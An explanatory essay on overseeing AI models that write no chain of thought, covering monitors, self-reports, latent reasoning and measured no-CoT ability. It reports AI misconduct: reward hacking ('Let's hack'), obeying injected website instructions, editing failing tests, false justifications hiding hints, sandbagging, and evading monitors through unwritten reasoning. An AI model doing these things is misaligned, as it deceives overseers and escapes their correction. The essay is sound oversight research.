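# Whether models that write no chain of thought can be monitored through self-reports

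## Which models leave no written reasoning to read

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of overseeing an AI system by reading the text it writes while it works on a task. A person or a program checks that text for signs of behavior the developers don't want, such as cheating on a test or attacking a computer the system has no permission to access. Some AI systems write no such text, so this method can't be used on them. One possible substitute is the self-report, a statement that a model makes about itself, usually because someone asked. How useful a self-report is depends on what kind of system gives it and what the report is about.

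### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network made of a stack of layers, each of which transforms numbers and passes the result to the next. Training sets the strengths of the connections between layers. The numbers the network computes as it runs are called activations, and one run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. Each pass produces one token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on language models that play chess, describes the last stage as two steps, in which the final layer produces a single vector (a list of numbers) and the model then converts that vector into a token. The model adds the token to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. The number of layers stays the same however hard the question is.

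A model asked to calculate 17 × 6 − 35 may write only "67". It may have computed the intermediate product, 102, in its activations, or it may have reached 67 by some other route, and someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which. If the model instead writes "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 − 35 = 67", the 102 is in the text, and every later forward pass takes it as part of the input. A chain of thought is text of this kind, which a model generates before its answer or action and reads back as it continues. Steps that a model carries out in its activations without putting them into words are unwritten reasoning.

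Researchers first obtained chains of thought by prompting models to think out loud, which made them better at hard tasks. Developers later began using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, to train reasoning models to write a chain of thought before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this difference matters for oversight. When an ordinary model thinks out loud on request, its text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. A reasoning model's training mostly rewards the final answer and shapes the chain of thought only indirectly, through its contribution to that answer. The chain of thought may therefore contain things that training would penalise in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

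### What a monitor reads, and how often it is wrong

A monitor is a person or program that reads evidence about a model's behaviour and flags suspected misconduct. AI models already do much of this work. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, notes that companies, third-party organisations and governments use AI models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

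The evidence for monitoring a model includes its actions (the commands it runs and the tools it calls) and its outputs (what it hands over at the end, such as an answer, a file or a piece of code). It also includes the chain of thought, if there is one, and the activations, which a developer with access to the network can record. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes a now common arrangement for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. A second language model reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. If the reviewer flags something, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely.

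How well any of this works depends on the model's monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines the term broadly, as the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The definition does not mention chains of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) likewise allow that actions or activations might provide monitorability, but they add that their employer, OpenAI, has so far also relied on the chain of thought.

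A monitor's true positive rate is the share of real cases of misconduct that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Judging a monitor requires both rates, and their practical effect depends on how rare misconduct is. If ten of 10,000 records of agents at work contain misconduct, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% catches nine of the ten but also raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in fifty is real.

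Developers deal with this by stacking monitors. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises one such system, which OpenAI set out on 29 October 2026. Small classifiers, called activation probes, check the model's activations for suspicious patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. A language model then reviews whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the activity they let through, by reading the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent examines what this reviewer flags. Because of the probes' sensitivity, frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip them and go straight to the reviewer. The system uses actions, written reasoning and activations, so losing one of them would weaken it but not disable it.

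Experiments on chains of thought often use a stricter score. Researchers insert a cue into a question, for instance a hint that points to one of the answers, and a monitor then judges from the chain of thought alone whether the cue influenced the model. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores the monitor as follows:

g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

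TPR is the true positive rate. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of negative cases that the monitor does not flag, or one minus the false positive rate. TNR₀ covers runs without a cue, and TNR₁ covers runs where the cue was present but the model did not give the cued answer. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a monitor that flags every run or none gets 0.

Accounting for false alarms can change a result. In one setting, *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared an unannounced nudge with an explicit instruction to follow the nudge. The explicit instruction raised the true positive rate by 11 points, but g-mean² rose only from 0.486 to 0.496 because false alarms offset most of the gain. Some false alarms occur when a model declines to follow the nudge but repeats the instruction in its chain of thought, and the monitor counts the repetition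 as influence. Any proposal to replace written reasoning with self-reports should be tested on both true positives and false alarms, because a model that confesses to everything has a perfect true positive rate.

### Four kinds of system without a chain of thought

The plainest case is a language model that answers directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, gives an example adapted from real responses. The riddle is to name something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then explained, line by line, why that fitted. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in writing before settling on the coffee bean. The first model's explanation resembles reasoning, but it came after the answer and so cannot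 have helped to produce it. A monitor that treated it as a chain of thought would misjudge what kind of evidence it had.

A reasoning model can also write nothing on a particular step. Some developers train for this, since written reasoning takes time and computation. *KAT-V1* (2025) describes a model that chooses whether to reason in text before it answers. Across ten benchmark tasks, the share of cases in which it did so fell from about 90% to 66% during training, while the average response shrank from 9,887 tokens to 8,037. OpenAI also found that some successful simulated attacks by its model GPT-6 Astra consisted of tool calls with no chain of thought, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. This makes oversight harder, because the same model can leave a full record on one step and none on the next, and a missing record does not show that the model did no reasoning.

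Latent reasoning models take more steps before they answer, but they don't write those steps in words. Such a model, like the research system Coconut, feeds the vector from its final layer back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. Usage varies on whether this makes it a reasoning model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) counts Coconut as one because the extra computation leaves an artefact, even if that artefact is a list of activations. Korbak and colleagues keep the term for models that reason in text. Their narrower definition suits the present question better, since a person can read a chain of thought but not a list of vectors. The broader definition is still useful because it recognises that a latent reasoning model leaves something a developer could store. The model also still answers in language, so an overseer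 can ask it questions.

An overseer cannot get a self-report from a system that has no language output. A game-playing policy (a rule, here a trained network, that maps situations to actions) takes in a board position and outputs a move. *A Concrete Roadmap* gives AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as its example of a system that is not a reasoning model, because a reasoning model has to take in and put out language. Such a system can neither receive nor answer the question "why did you play there?" The speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, recalls that ten years ago researchers expected AI agents in general to be networks like this, which reason in vectors and which people can supervise only by watching their behaviour.

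A game-playing policy doesn't produce language, but its activations can still be recorded. Someone could also train a separate reporter, a second network that takes those activations as input and describes them in words. This would be a self-report only in a loose sense, because the description would come from the reporter, and any error in it might be due to the reporter's training rather than the policy. A language model that answers directly also leaves no written reasoning, but it can answer questions about itself in words, as self-reports require.

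### What a self-report can be about

Korbak and colleagues suggest in passing that monitors might question an agent as well as read its output. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent edits the test instead of fixing the program. The programmer could ask what the agent did (whether it changed the test file), why it did it, and what state it was in (whether it thought at the time that the change was forbidden).

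The question about the act is the easiest to check. The programmer can compare the agent's answer with the file's history and the logged commands, which could expose a lie about the edit. This check isn't available if the agent works where its actions aren't logged. Records also may not settle questions that seem to be about conduct but are partly about intent, such as "Did you try your best?", because a deliberately weak performance and an honest failure can leave the same record.

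The records are much less help in establishing why the agent made the edit. It may have misread the instruction, judged the test to be faulty, or taken the quickest way to a pass, and the edit looks the same in each case. The cue experiments face the same difficulty even under laboratory conditions. If 60 runs in 100 give the cued answer when the cue is present, and 20 in 100 give it when the cue is absent, then at least 40 of the 60 cued answers must be due to the cue, but nobody can tell which ones. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* explains, in describing its score, that researchers cannot tell whether the cue caused an individual response or the model would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers can estimate causes across many runs, but they have nothing to check a self-report about a single run against, and that is the kind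 of report an overseer investigating an incident would want.

Reports about a state are even harder to check from outside. The transcript may not show whether the agent took the edit to be forbidden, how confident it was, or which goal it was pursuing. Any trace would then be in the activations, which someone would have to interpret before using them to check the model's report. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating the state themselves and then asking about it, but an overseer of a deployed system cannot. The answers that would tell an overseer most about future misconduct are therefore mostly the hardest to verify.

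There are three broad views on how to oversee a model that writes no chain of thought. The first is that overseers should rely only on written reasoning. On this view, questioning a model can't make up for the absence of written reasoning, so developers should try to keep models that reason in text. Korbak and colleagues come close to this when they ask developers to weigh the loss of a readable chain of thought before adopting a new architecture, although they recommend monitoring the chain of thought alongside other safety methods. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, similarly describes written reasoning as a fragile source of insight that could be lost to technical and commercial pressures. The second view is that overseers should ask the model about itself, because a model that can use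 language can describe its acts, reasons and states even if it wrote nothing down beforehand, and training might make those descriptions more accurate. The third is that overseers should record and decode the model's activations, which produces an internal log that doesn't depend on the model's self-reports.

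## Why written reasoning is evidence only about the system that wrote it

The case for relying on written reasoning alone is partly that it is convenient to read, and partly that a language model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer on hard enough tasks. Korbak and colleagues base their argument for chain-of-thought monitoring on this need, which also explains why text from another source is a poor substitute.

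### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all frontier language models are Transformers, a type of network that keeps a separate column of activations for each token. At every layer, a column takes in results from the layer below, both its own and those of earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but it can't move back down. If each layer performs one step, a model with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 steps in sequence, each depending on the one before.

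A model can return a result to its first layer by writing a token, which all 80 layers can then build on in the next forward pass. A model that writes ten tokens before its answer gets eleven passes, so its longest possible series of dependent steps grows from 80 to 880. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as working memory that stores intermediate results for further reasoning. They conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a Transformer must pass through the chain of thought at some point.

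The limit applies to the number of steps that depend on one another, not to the total amount of work. Adding 128 numbers one after another takes 127 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on takes seven rounds. Likewise, a problem that looks long to a person may take a model few sequential steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for earlier models. The architecture sets a limit, but we can't tell from the architecture which tasks exceed that limit for a given model.

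The argument also applies to tokens outside a labelled chain of thought. When a model reads back a tool call, a code comment or a line in a notes file, that text also enters at the model's first layer. An agent that writes no chain of thought but makes hundreds of tool calls can still carry a long line of reasoning through its actions, and a monitor would have to look for it there.

The architecture guarantees that information passes through the text, but people may still be unable to understand it. A model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human writing gives them a strong tendency to use language as people do. Their "externalized reasoning property" combines two claims. On sufficiently hard tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people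 can understand that chain of thought. The first claim follows from the network's design, but the second is an observation about current models, and they warn that much more reinforcement learning could make it false.

A conclusion about safety also requires the premise that the most harmful acts need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues consider this likely for acts that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. But they leave the question open and expect some dangerous actions to take little reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. Even if the premise is true, a model's readable text can include the harmless steps and omit harmful ones that occur in its activations. The argument also doesn't apply to latent reasoning models, which send vectors back to the lower layers without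 turning them into words.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reason in text. It may be unable to do the task otherwise (necessity), or it may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to (propensity). When the coding agent edits a failing test instead of fixing the program, the edit is a short step, and nothing in the architecture forces the agent to write its plan down first. If the agent does write it down, the monitor can read the plan only because of this tendency.

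Models' habit of writing out their reasoning has been useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues report that models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward function. Another model, misled by instructions planted on a website, wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of this success depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on their habit of doing so. The difference matters because a model that learned that people were reading its reasoning could lose the habit, but it would still need to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks.

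A reasoning model can write something as damaging as "Let's hack" because its training mostly rewards the result. Writing this does not lower the reward if the result scores well, whereas admitting the hack in the answer could. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought with activations, which training also shapes but does not grade. A self-report is an output, like the answer, and training may have graded many similar outputs. A chain of thought can therefore have two advantages over a self-report: the model needed the text to do the task, and training did not grade it.

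Developers can easily lose the second advantage. They may grade the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter or to remove offensive content. Even if they grade only answers, the same weights usually produce both the answer and the reasoning, so training a model to give answers that look good can change how its reasoning looks. Human raters who see the chain of thought may prefer answers with agreeable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also describe a slower effect, in which developers use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that models can cheat on, and over several training runs may select for reasoning that the monitor doesn't catch.

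OpenAI's recent models suggest that the concern is practical. The model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The later GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to a system card passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

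### Text before the act and text after it

A chain of thought and a later report can contain the same words, but they have different causal positions:

- **Chain of thought:** input → internal state → text → action
- **Later report:** input → internal state → action, with the report branching off afterwards

In the first structure, the text helps produce the action, so changing the text can change what the model does. If someone alters "17 × 6 = 102" to "17 × 6 = 112" before the model continues, the model may well answer 77 instead of 67. In the second structure, the model acts before it writes the report. Altering a later explanation of the answer 67 can't change that answer, though the altered explanation may influence what the model does next if it stays in the conversation.

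*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) gave an early test of this difference. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the method as corrupting a model's chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. One version replaces the whole text with filler. If the answer stays the same, the text was contributing little to it. A chain of thought can therefore come before an answer and contribute little to it, so an overseer has to test whether the model used it.

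No such test exists for a later report, but the report could still be accurate if the model's internal state caused it. A thermometer reading doesn't warm the room, yet it is good evidence of the temperature because the temperature causes the reading. A later report is less constrained than written reasoning, however, because the model doesn't use it to reach the answer. A model that needs the number 102 for its next step has to write down 102, or something that carries the same information, whereas a wrong account given after the answer doesn't affect the answer. The model also has access to the question and its own reply, so it can compose plausible steps between them, as any other reader could.

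### Reasoning borrowed from another run

An overseer who wants to understand what a model did without a chain of thought might look for written reasoning elsewhere.

When a model writes no chain of thought, one option is to give the same task to a reasoning model. Its text shows one way to reach an answer and gives a rough idea of how much reasoning the task takes, but the original model may have used a different method. For 17 × 6 − 35, the reasoning model might calculate 102 − 35, while the original model might have calculated 20 × 6 − 18 − 35, which also gives 67. The riddle about the thing that is dark in the morning light is a clearer example. The reasoning model's text leads to coffee beans, so it can't explain why the other model answered "a sugar cube".

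Another model's text counts as evidence about an action if it helped cause that action. Suppose one model writes a plan and a second carries it out. The plan helped cause the action, so the system under investigation is the pair of models. If the second model departs from the plan, the overseer can't use the plan to explain why.

Rerunning a model with its reasoning switched on may not reveal why it acted as it did without reasoning. The weights are the same, so the model has the same knowledge and probably many of the same tendencies, but the rerun is a different computation. Its later passes read text that didn't exist in the original run, and that text may lead to a different action. Suppose an agent edited a test without writing anything first, and 70 of 100 reruns with reasoning contain a plan to edit the test because the program is hard to fix. The reruns would be good evidence of what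 the model tends to do, and why, when it reasons in writing. They would support only a guess about the original run, in which the agent may have had the same motive or may have edited the test out of a learned habit, without considering how hard the program was to fix.

The overseer can strengthen the guess by varying the task. If the agent, both with and without written reasoning, stops editing the test when the program becomes easy to fix, difficulty probably matters in both modes. As in the cue experiments, though, a pattern across many runs can't establish why the agent acted as it did in a particular run.

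The remaining option is to prompt a non-reasoning model to explain itself. If the prompt asks the model to think step by step before it answers, the text can contribute to the answer, but that answer is a new one from a new run. The text is also harder to trust as candid than a reasoning model's chain of thought, because prompted reasoning is under pressure to look helpful and harmless.

If the overseer asks for an explanation after the act, the explanation can't have influenced the act, but it can have a causal link to the original run that another model's reasoning lacks. In a Transformer, later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so as long as the original exchange is still in the model's input, those activations are available while it writes the explanation. The model may ignore them and rationalise the visible text. Still, an overseer who judges evidence by its causal connection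 to the act has more reason to question the original model than to read another model's reasoning. People who would rely only on chains of thought can consistently reject both kinds of evidence, but they can't present another model's chain of thought as safer than the original model's self-report.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Even a model's own chain of thought can leave out what decided its answer. The cue experiments can show this when the cue hints at an answer other than the model's own. Researchers take the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, before reasoning models existed in their present form, and concluded that chains of thought were systematically unfaithful, meaning they misrepresented how the model reached its answers.

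Reasoning models still often leave out of their written reasoning what influenced their answers. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. The reward was for the choice of answer, so this result casts some doubt on the idea that ungraded reasoning tends to be candid.

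Supporters of chain-of-thought monitoring can reply that a hint is an easy case. A model needs hardly any serial reasoning to copy an answer it has been given, so the experiment measures its propensity to write out its reasoning, not whether it needs to. Korbak and colleagues make a similar complaint about faithfulness tests, which typically use simple questions and don't separate the two. The reply is fair, but supporters who make it must accept that a chain of thought may omit an influence that takes only a short step to act on. Editing a test file instead of fixing the program could be such a step.

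Zaman and Srivastava, whose paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, dispute what the hint experiments show. They argue that a chain of thought compresses a computation spread across the whole network into a short narrative, and that some omissions result from this compression. They first reproduced the usual finding with three small non-reasoning models. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata that gave the answer, or black squares marking an option. In every setting, when a model switched its answer, its chain of thought failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time.

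They then applied other tests to these supposedly unfaithful texts. Replacing the chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. The text had influenced the answer in those cases, although in most of the others the answer stayed the same without it. A second test trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a chain of thought. For the same model, at least half of the chains of thought that the researchers could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

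Their most informative experiment separates the two routes by which a hint can affect an answer: directly, or through the chain of thought. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer when it reads question x and chain of thought c. Let x_h be the question with the hint added, and c_h the chain of thought the model writes when it sees the hint. Averaged over questions, the two effects are:

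direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect isolates the influence of the text, because the model reads a chain of thought written under the influence of the hint but never sees the hint itself. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought did not mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was the subtler black squares. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, however, the chain of thought made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in the metadata.

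This is good evidence that a chain of thought can carry a hint's influence without naming the hint, but it is less reassuring for a monitor. If a professor's opinion leads the model to write three arguments for option B, and those arguments lead it to choose B, the text did contribute to the choice. But a reader has no way to know that the professor's opinion prompted the arguments.

Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. With the professor hint, one small model mentioned it at least once in close to 90% of cases when given 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. If a model mentions a hint with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a p of 13% gives about 89% after 16 attempts. Repeated sampling would therefore help someone auditing a model's general tendencies, but someone investigating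 a single incident usually has one chain of thought, so the relevant number for them is the 13%. With the metadata and the black squares, further attempts made little difference for the small models, so some influences may rarely be mentioned however many chains of thought an overseer samples.

The paper's exact rates are uncertain because the language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint detected only 31% of real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and with forgotten steps on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held.

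### What a monitor gains from an incomplete record

Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete but argue that they can still add a layer of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs, its chain of thought reveals the misconduct in a quarter of those, and one innocent run in a thousand contains something equally suspicious. A suspicious chain of thought then raises the probability of misconduct from 1% to about 72%, while a clean one lowers it only to about 0.75%. An overseer therefore learns almost nothing from a clean chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues caution that, on tasks a model can do without thinking out loud, monitoring its reasoning doesn't by itself produce strong evidence of safety.

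Chains of thought can also contain information that the actions lack. Exame describes a November 2026 study in which OpenAI checked whether six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real Codex use. Such suspicion affects how far developers can trust the test, but a list of commands would not normally reveal it. The figures count only suspicions that the models wrote down.

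A comparison from UK AISI's testing suggests that extra text can make a monitor worse, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame, the monitor missed the violation in 19% of the records when it was given only the actions and in 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought. Exame draws on the developer's system card, in all likelihood OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out a week before the article. The card doesn't give the number of records compared or explain why the monitor did worse with the chain of thought.

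The monitor may have missed more violations because the reasoning made them look justified. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research that suggests the same. UK AISI raises another possibility, that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The same model acted as monitor with and without the reasoning, so shared blind spots could explain the increase in misses only if they were specific to the reasoning. The monitor may also have become more lenient in general. It would then have raised fewer false alarms too, but Exame reports only the misses.

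The result comes from one simulation, and other experiments suggest the opposite. Exame mentions work presented at ICML in which reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems they had missed from the actions alone. A developer could use both arrangements, with one monitor reading only the actions and a second reading the actions and the reasoning, and further review whenever either raises a flag. On the records in the British comparison, such a pair could have missed at most 19%, but with more false alarms. Only the first monitor would be available for a model with no chain of thought, and it was the better of the two in that comparison.

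## How much models can now work out without writing it down

A model needs to write out its reasoning for a harmful act only if the act takes more reasoning than the model can do in its activations, so an overseer who reads the chain of thought could miss harms that take less. Researchers can estimate this limit for a given model by telling it not to write any working and seeing which problems it still solves.

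### Testing a model that must answer at once

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of this kind from September 2026 ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). The testers instructed the model not to plan, check its work or use any scratch space, and to give the final answer as the first token of its reply. Astra complied, and its replies contained no reasoning tokens. Of the 37 problem sets, 31 have single-token answers and six require longer answers, such as a program. The single-token sets are the cleaner test, because a model writing a program can read the lines it has already written and build on them.

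Each problem comes with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need for it. The testers plot success against that time and fit a curve, which gives a 50% time horizon, the length of problem that the model solves half the time. In their main fit for short answers, the curve amounts to this:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^0.554

Here t is the human time for the problem, h is the horizon, 18.7 minutes, and the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, after a correction for lucky guesses. The chance of success falls slowly as problems get longer, from about 59% at ten minutes to about 26% at two hours. It reaches 80% only for problems of about a minute and a half, so Astra doesn't reliably solve every problem shorter than its 19-minute horizon.

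The 18.7-minute estimate also depends on the assumption that Astra would solve none of ten imaginary sets of problems, which would take people between two and 96 hours. The testers added these sets because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the real ones, and a curve fitted to problems that a model nearly always solves gives little information about where it begins to fail. The real data alone put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no usable upper limit. One reader objected that the curve fitted to the real data doesn't predict scores of zero on the imaginary sets. The testers answered that Astra already fails many much shorter puzzles, and that three imaginary sets, at 32, 64 and 128 hours, would be enough to bring the median estimate down to an hour. Dropping the sets that Astra had mastered, instead of adding imaginary ones, gives 9.2 minutes. The testers put the horizon between eight minutes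 and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI's December 2026 figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about six for earlier models come from mathematics alone. The September test cites an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes for Astra, also from mathematics. The difference between 30 and 40 minutes is small compared with the uncertainty in either test, and the two groups broadly agree on the figure. The rise from six minutes is harder to attribute to noise, because AISI measured it on one scale and one kind of problem.

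### What forty minutes of human time means

The 40 minutes is how long a student takes on these problems, while Astra answers in one forward pass or a few. The student's time includes false starts, slow arithmetic and attempts to remember a theorem, which a model doesn't have to repeat. A model may recall a similar problem from its training, or try several approaches in parallel in its activations. The scale therefore ranks problems by how hard they are for people, not by how many steps a model takes.

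The ranking holds only roughly from one kind of problem to another. In the September test, Astra answered all the arithmetic questions and 77% of the competition mathematics correctly, but only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles. In KenKen, the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy several sums at once. Astra's 50% horizon was about 24 minutes for the mathematics and 15 seconds for KenKen, nearly a hundredfold difference that a single overall figure does not show. Across the 16 sets that gave a usable horizon of their own, the median was two to three minutes.

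One set comes closer to measuring the number of serial steps, because its problems require a chain of lookups in which each depends on the result of the one before. An example is finding a person's manager, then that manager's office, then the building the office is in. Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, so it can do at least ten dependent steps in one forward pass. The test was too easy to show how many more it can do.

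The result also depends on how testers present the question. When they appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points, though it still wrote nothing before answering. Extra input tokens can't lengthen the longest series of dependent steps, so the gain presumably came from parallel computation at the added token positions. On a numerical strategy task, adding ten to a hundred numbers lowered the score. Testing with only one prompt format doesn't reveal the most a model can do, and a model that deliberately underperformed would also make the limit look lower than it is.

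The figure's implications are less clear for sabotage than for mathematics. A competition problem includes all the information needed to solve it. To plan how to copy a model's weights out of a company's network, an agent would need facts about the network that it has to discover by acting, and those actions leave a log. But a harmful act as short as editing a failing test is well within 40 minutes of human thought, and was probably within the earlier figure of six minutes.

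According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still regards monitoring as useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Astra's trouble with sudoku and KenKen fits that view, because both puzzles require a solver to track many constraints and revise earlier choices. But the institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might degrade. By December, Taylor and colleagues at the institute found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

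### Why unwritten reasoning is improving

OpenAI published its own account of the causes on 10 November 2026. Pachocki and colleagues examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text generated by other models. They compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine. They tracked two proxies for monitorability: a model's ability without a chain of thought, and its controllability, meaning how far it can shape its chain of thought when instructed to.

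Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that together they suggest models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. Their summary gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it doesn't show how much of Astra's improvement came from pretraining and how much from its architecture.

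They measure pretraining by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model whose answers to open mathematical problems impressed the company. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 40% to 47%.

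Getting better at predicting text may improve a model's unwritten reasoning, because people skip steps when they write. A textbook may go straight from 17 × 6 − 35 to 67. To predict the 67 with confidence, a model has to do the missing work in its activations, and pretraining rewards it for doing so across an enormous amount of text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with greater ability in the finished model without a chain of thought. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so the correlation alone can't show that better prediction is the cause.

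If better text prediction is the cause, supporters of chain-of-thought monitoring have a difficult problem. A developer can choose not to adopt a new architecture, but it can hardly choose not to improve text prediction, since that is the purpose of pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has nonetheless proposed something close to this. He wants the leading developers to agree on limits, set partly in terms of perplexity, that none will cross until the means of understanding and monitoring models reach a defined milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

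The finding on reinforcement learning does not necessarily contradict *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, which found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. The earlier paper used the g-mean² score to measure how well a monitor identified behaviour from what a model wrote, while controllability is a model's ability to control its text on request. A model can acquire this ability without using it in ordinary work. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitoring when they tried, and that the researchers don't take controllability as proof of intent to deceive.

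Earlier OpenAI research also suggests that developers can recover some of the lost monitorability. According to Инк, a relatively small model that writes a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes a short one, and overseers can monitor the small model more easily. But the small model also costs more to run, so a company that answers millions of requests has a reason to choose the stronger one.

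### Carrying results forward as vectors

Better pretraining lets a model do more with the layers it has. Two main kinds of architectural change can also let it take more steps in sequence before it has to write anything.

In 2024, Hao and colleagues built Coconut, which can work through intermediate steps without writing them down. An ordinary model working on 17 × 6 − 35 might write "102" before answering. Coconut instead feeds the final layer's vector back in as the next input, and it can do this several times before it returns to words and answers. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. The vector contains thousands of numbers, so it may hold the 102 together with a second approach to the problem and some indication of which approach looks better.

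The second way, which Geiping and colleagues explored in 2025, repeats a block of layers within one forward pass. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers AI among other subjects, gives a small example with four layers. The model runs layer 1, then layers 2 and 3 three times over, and then layer 4:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

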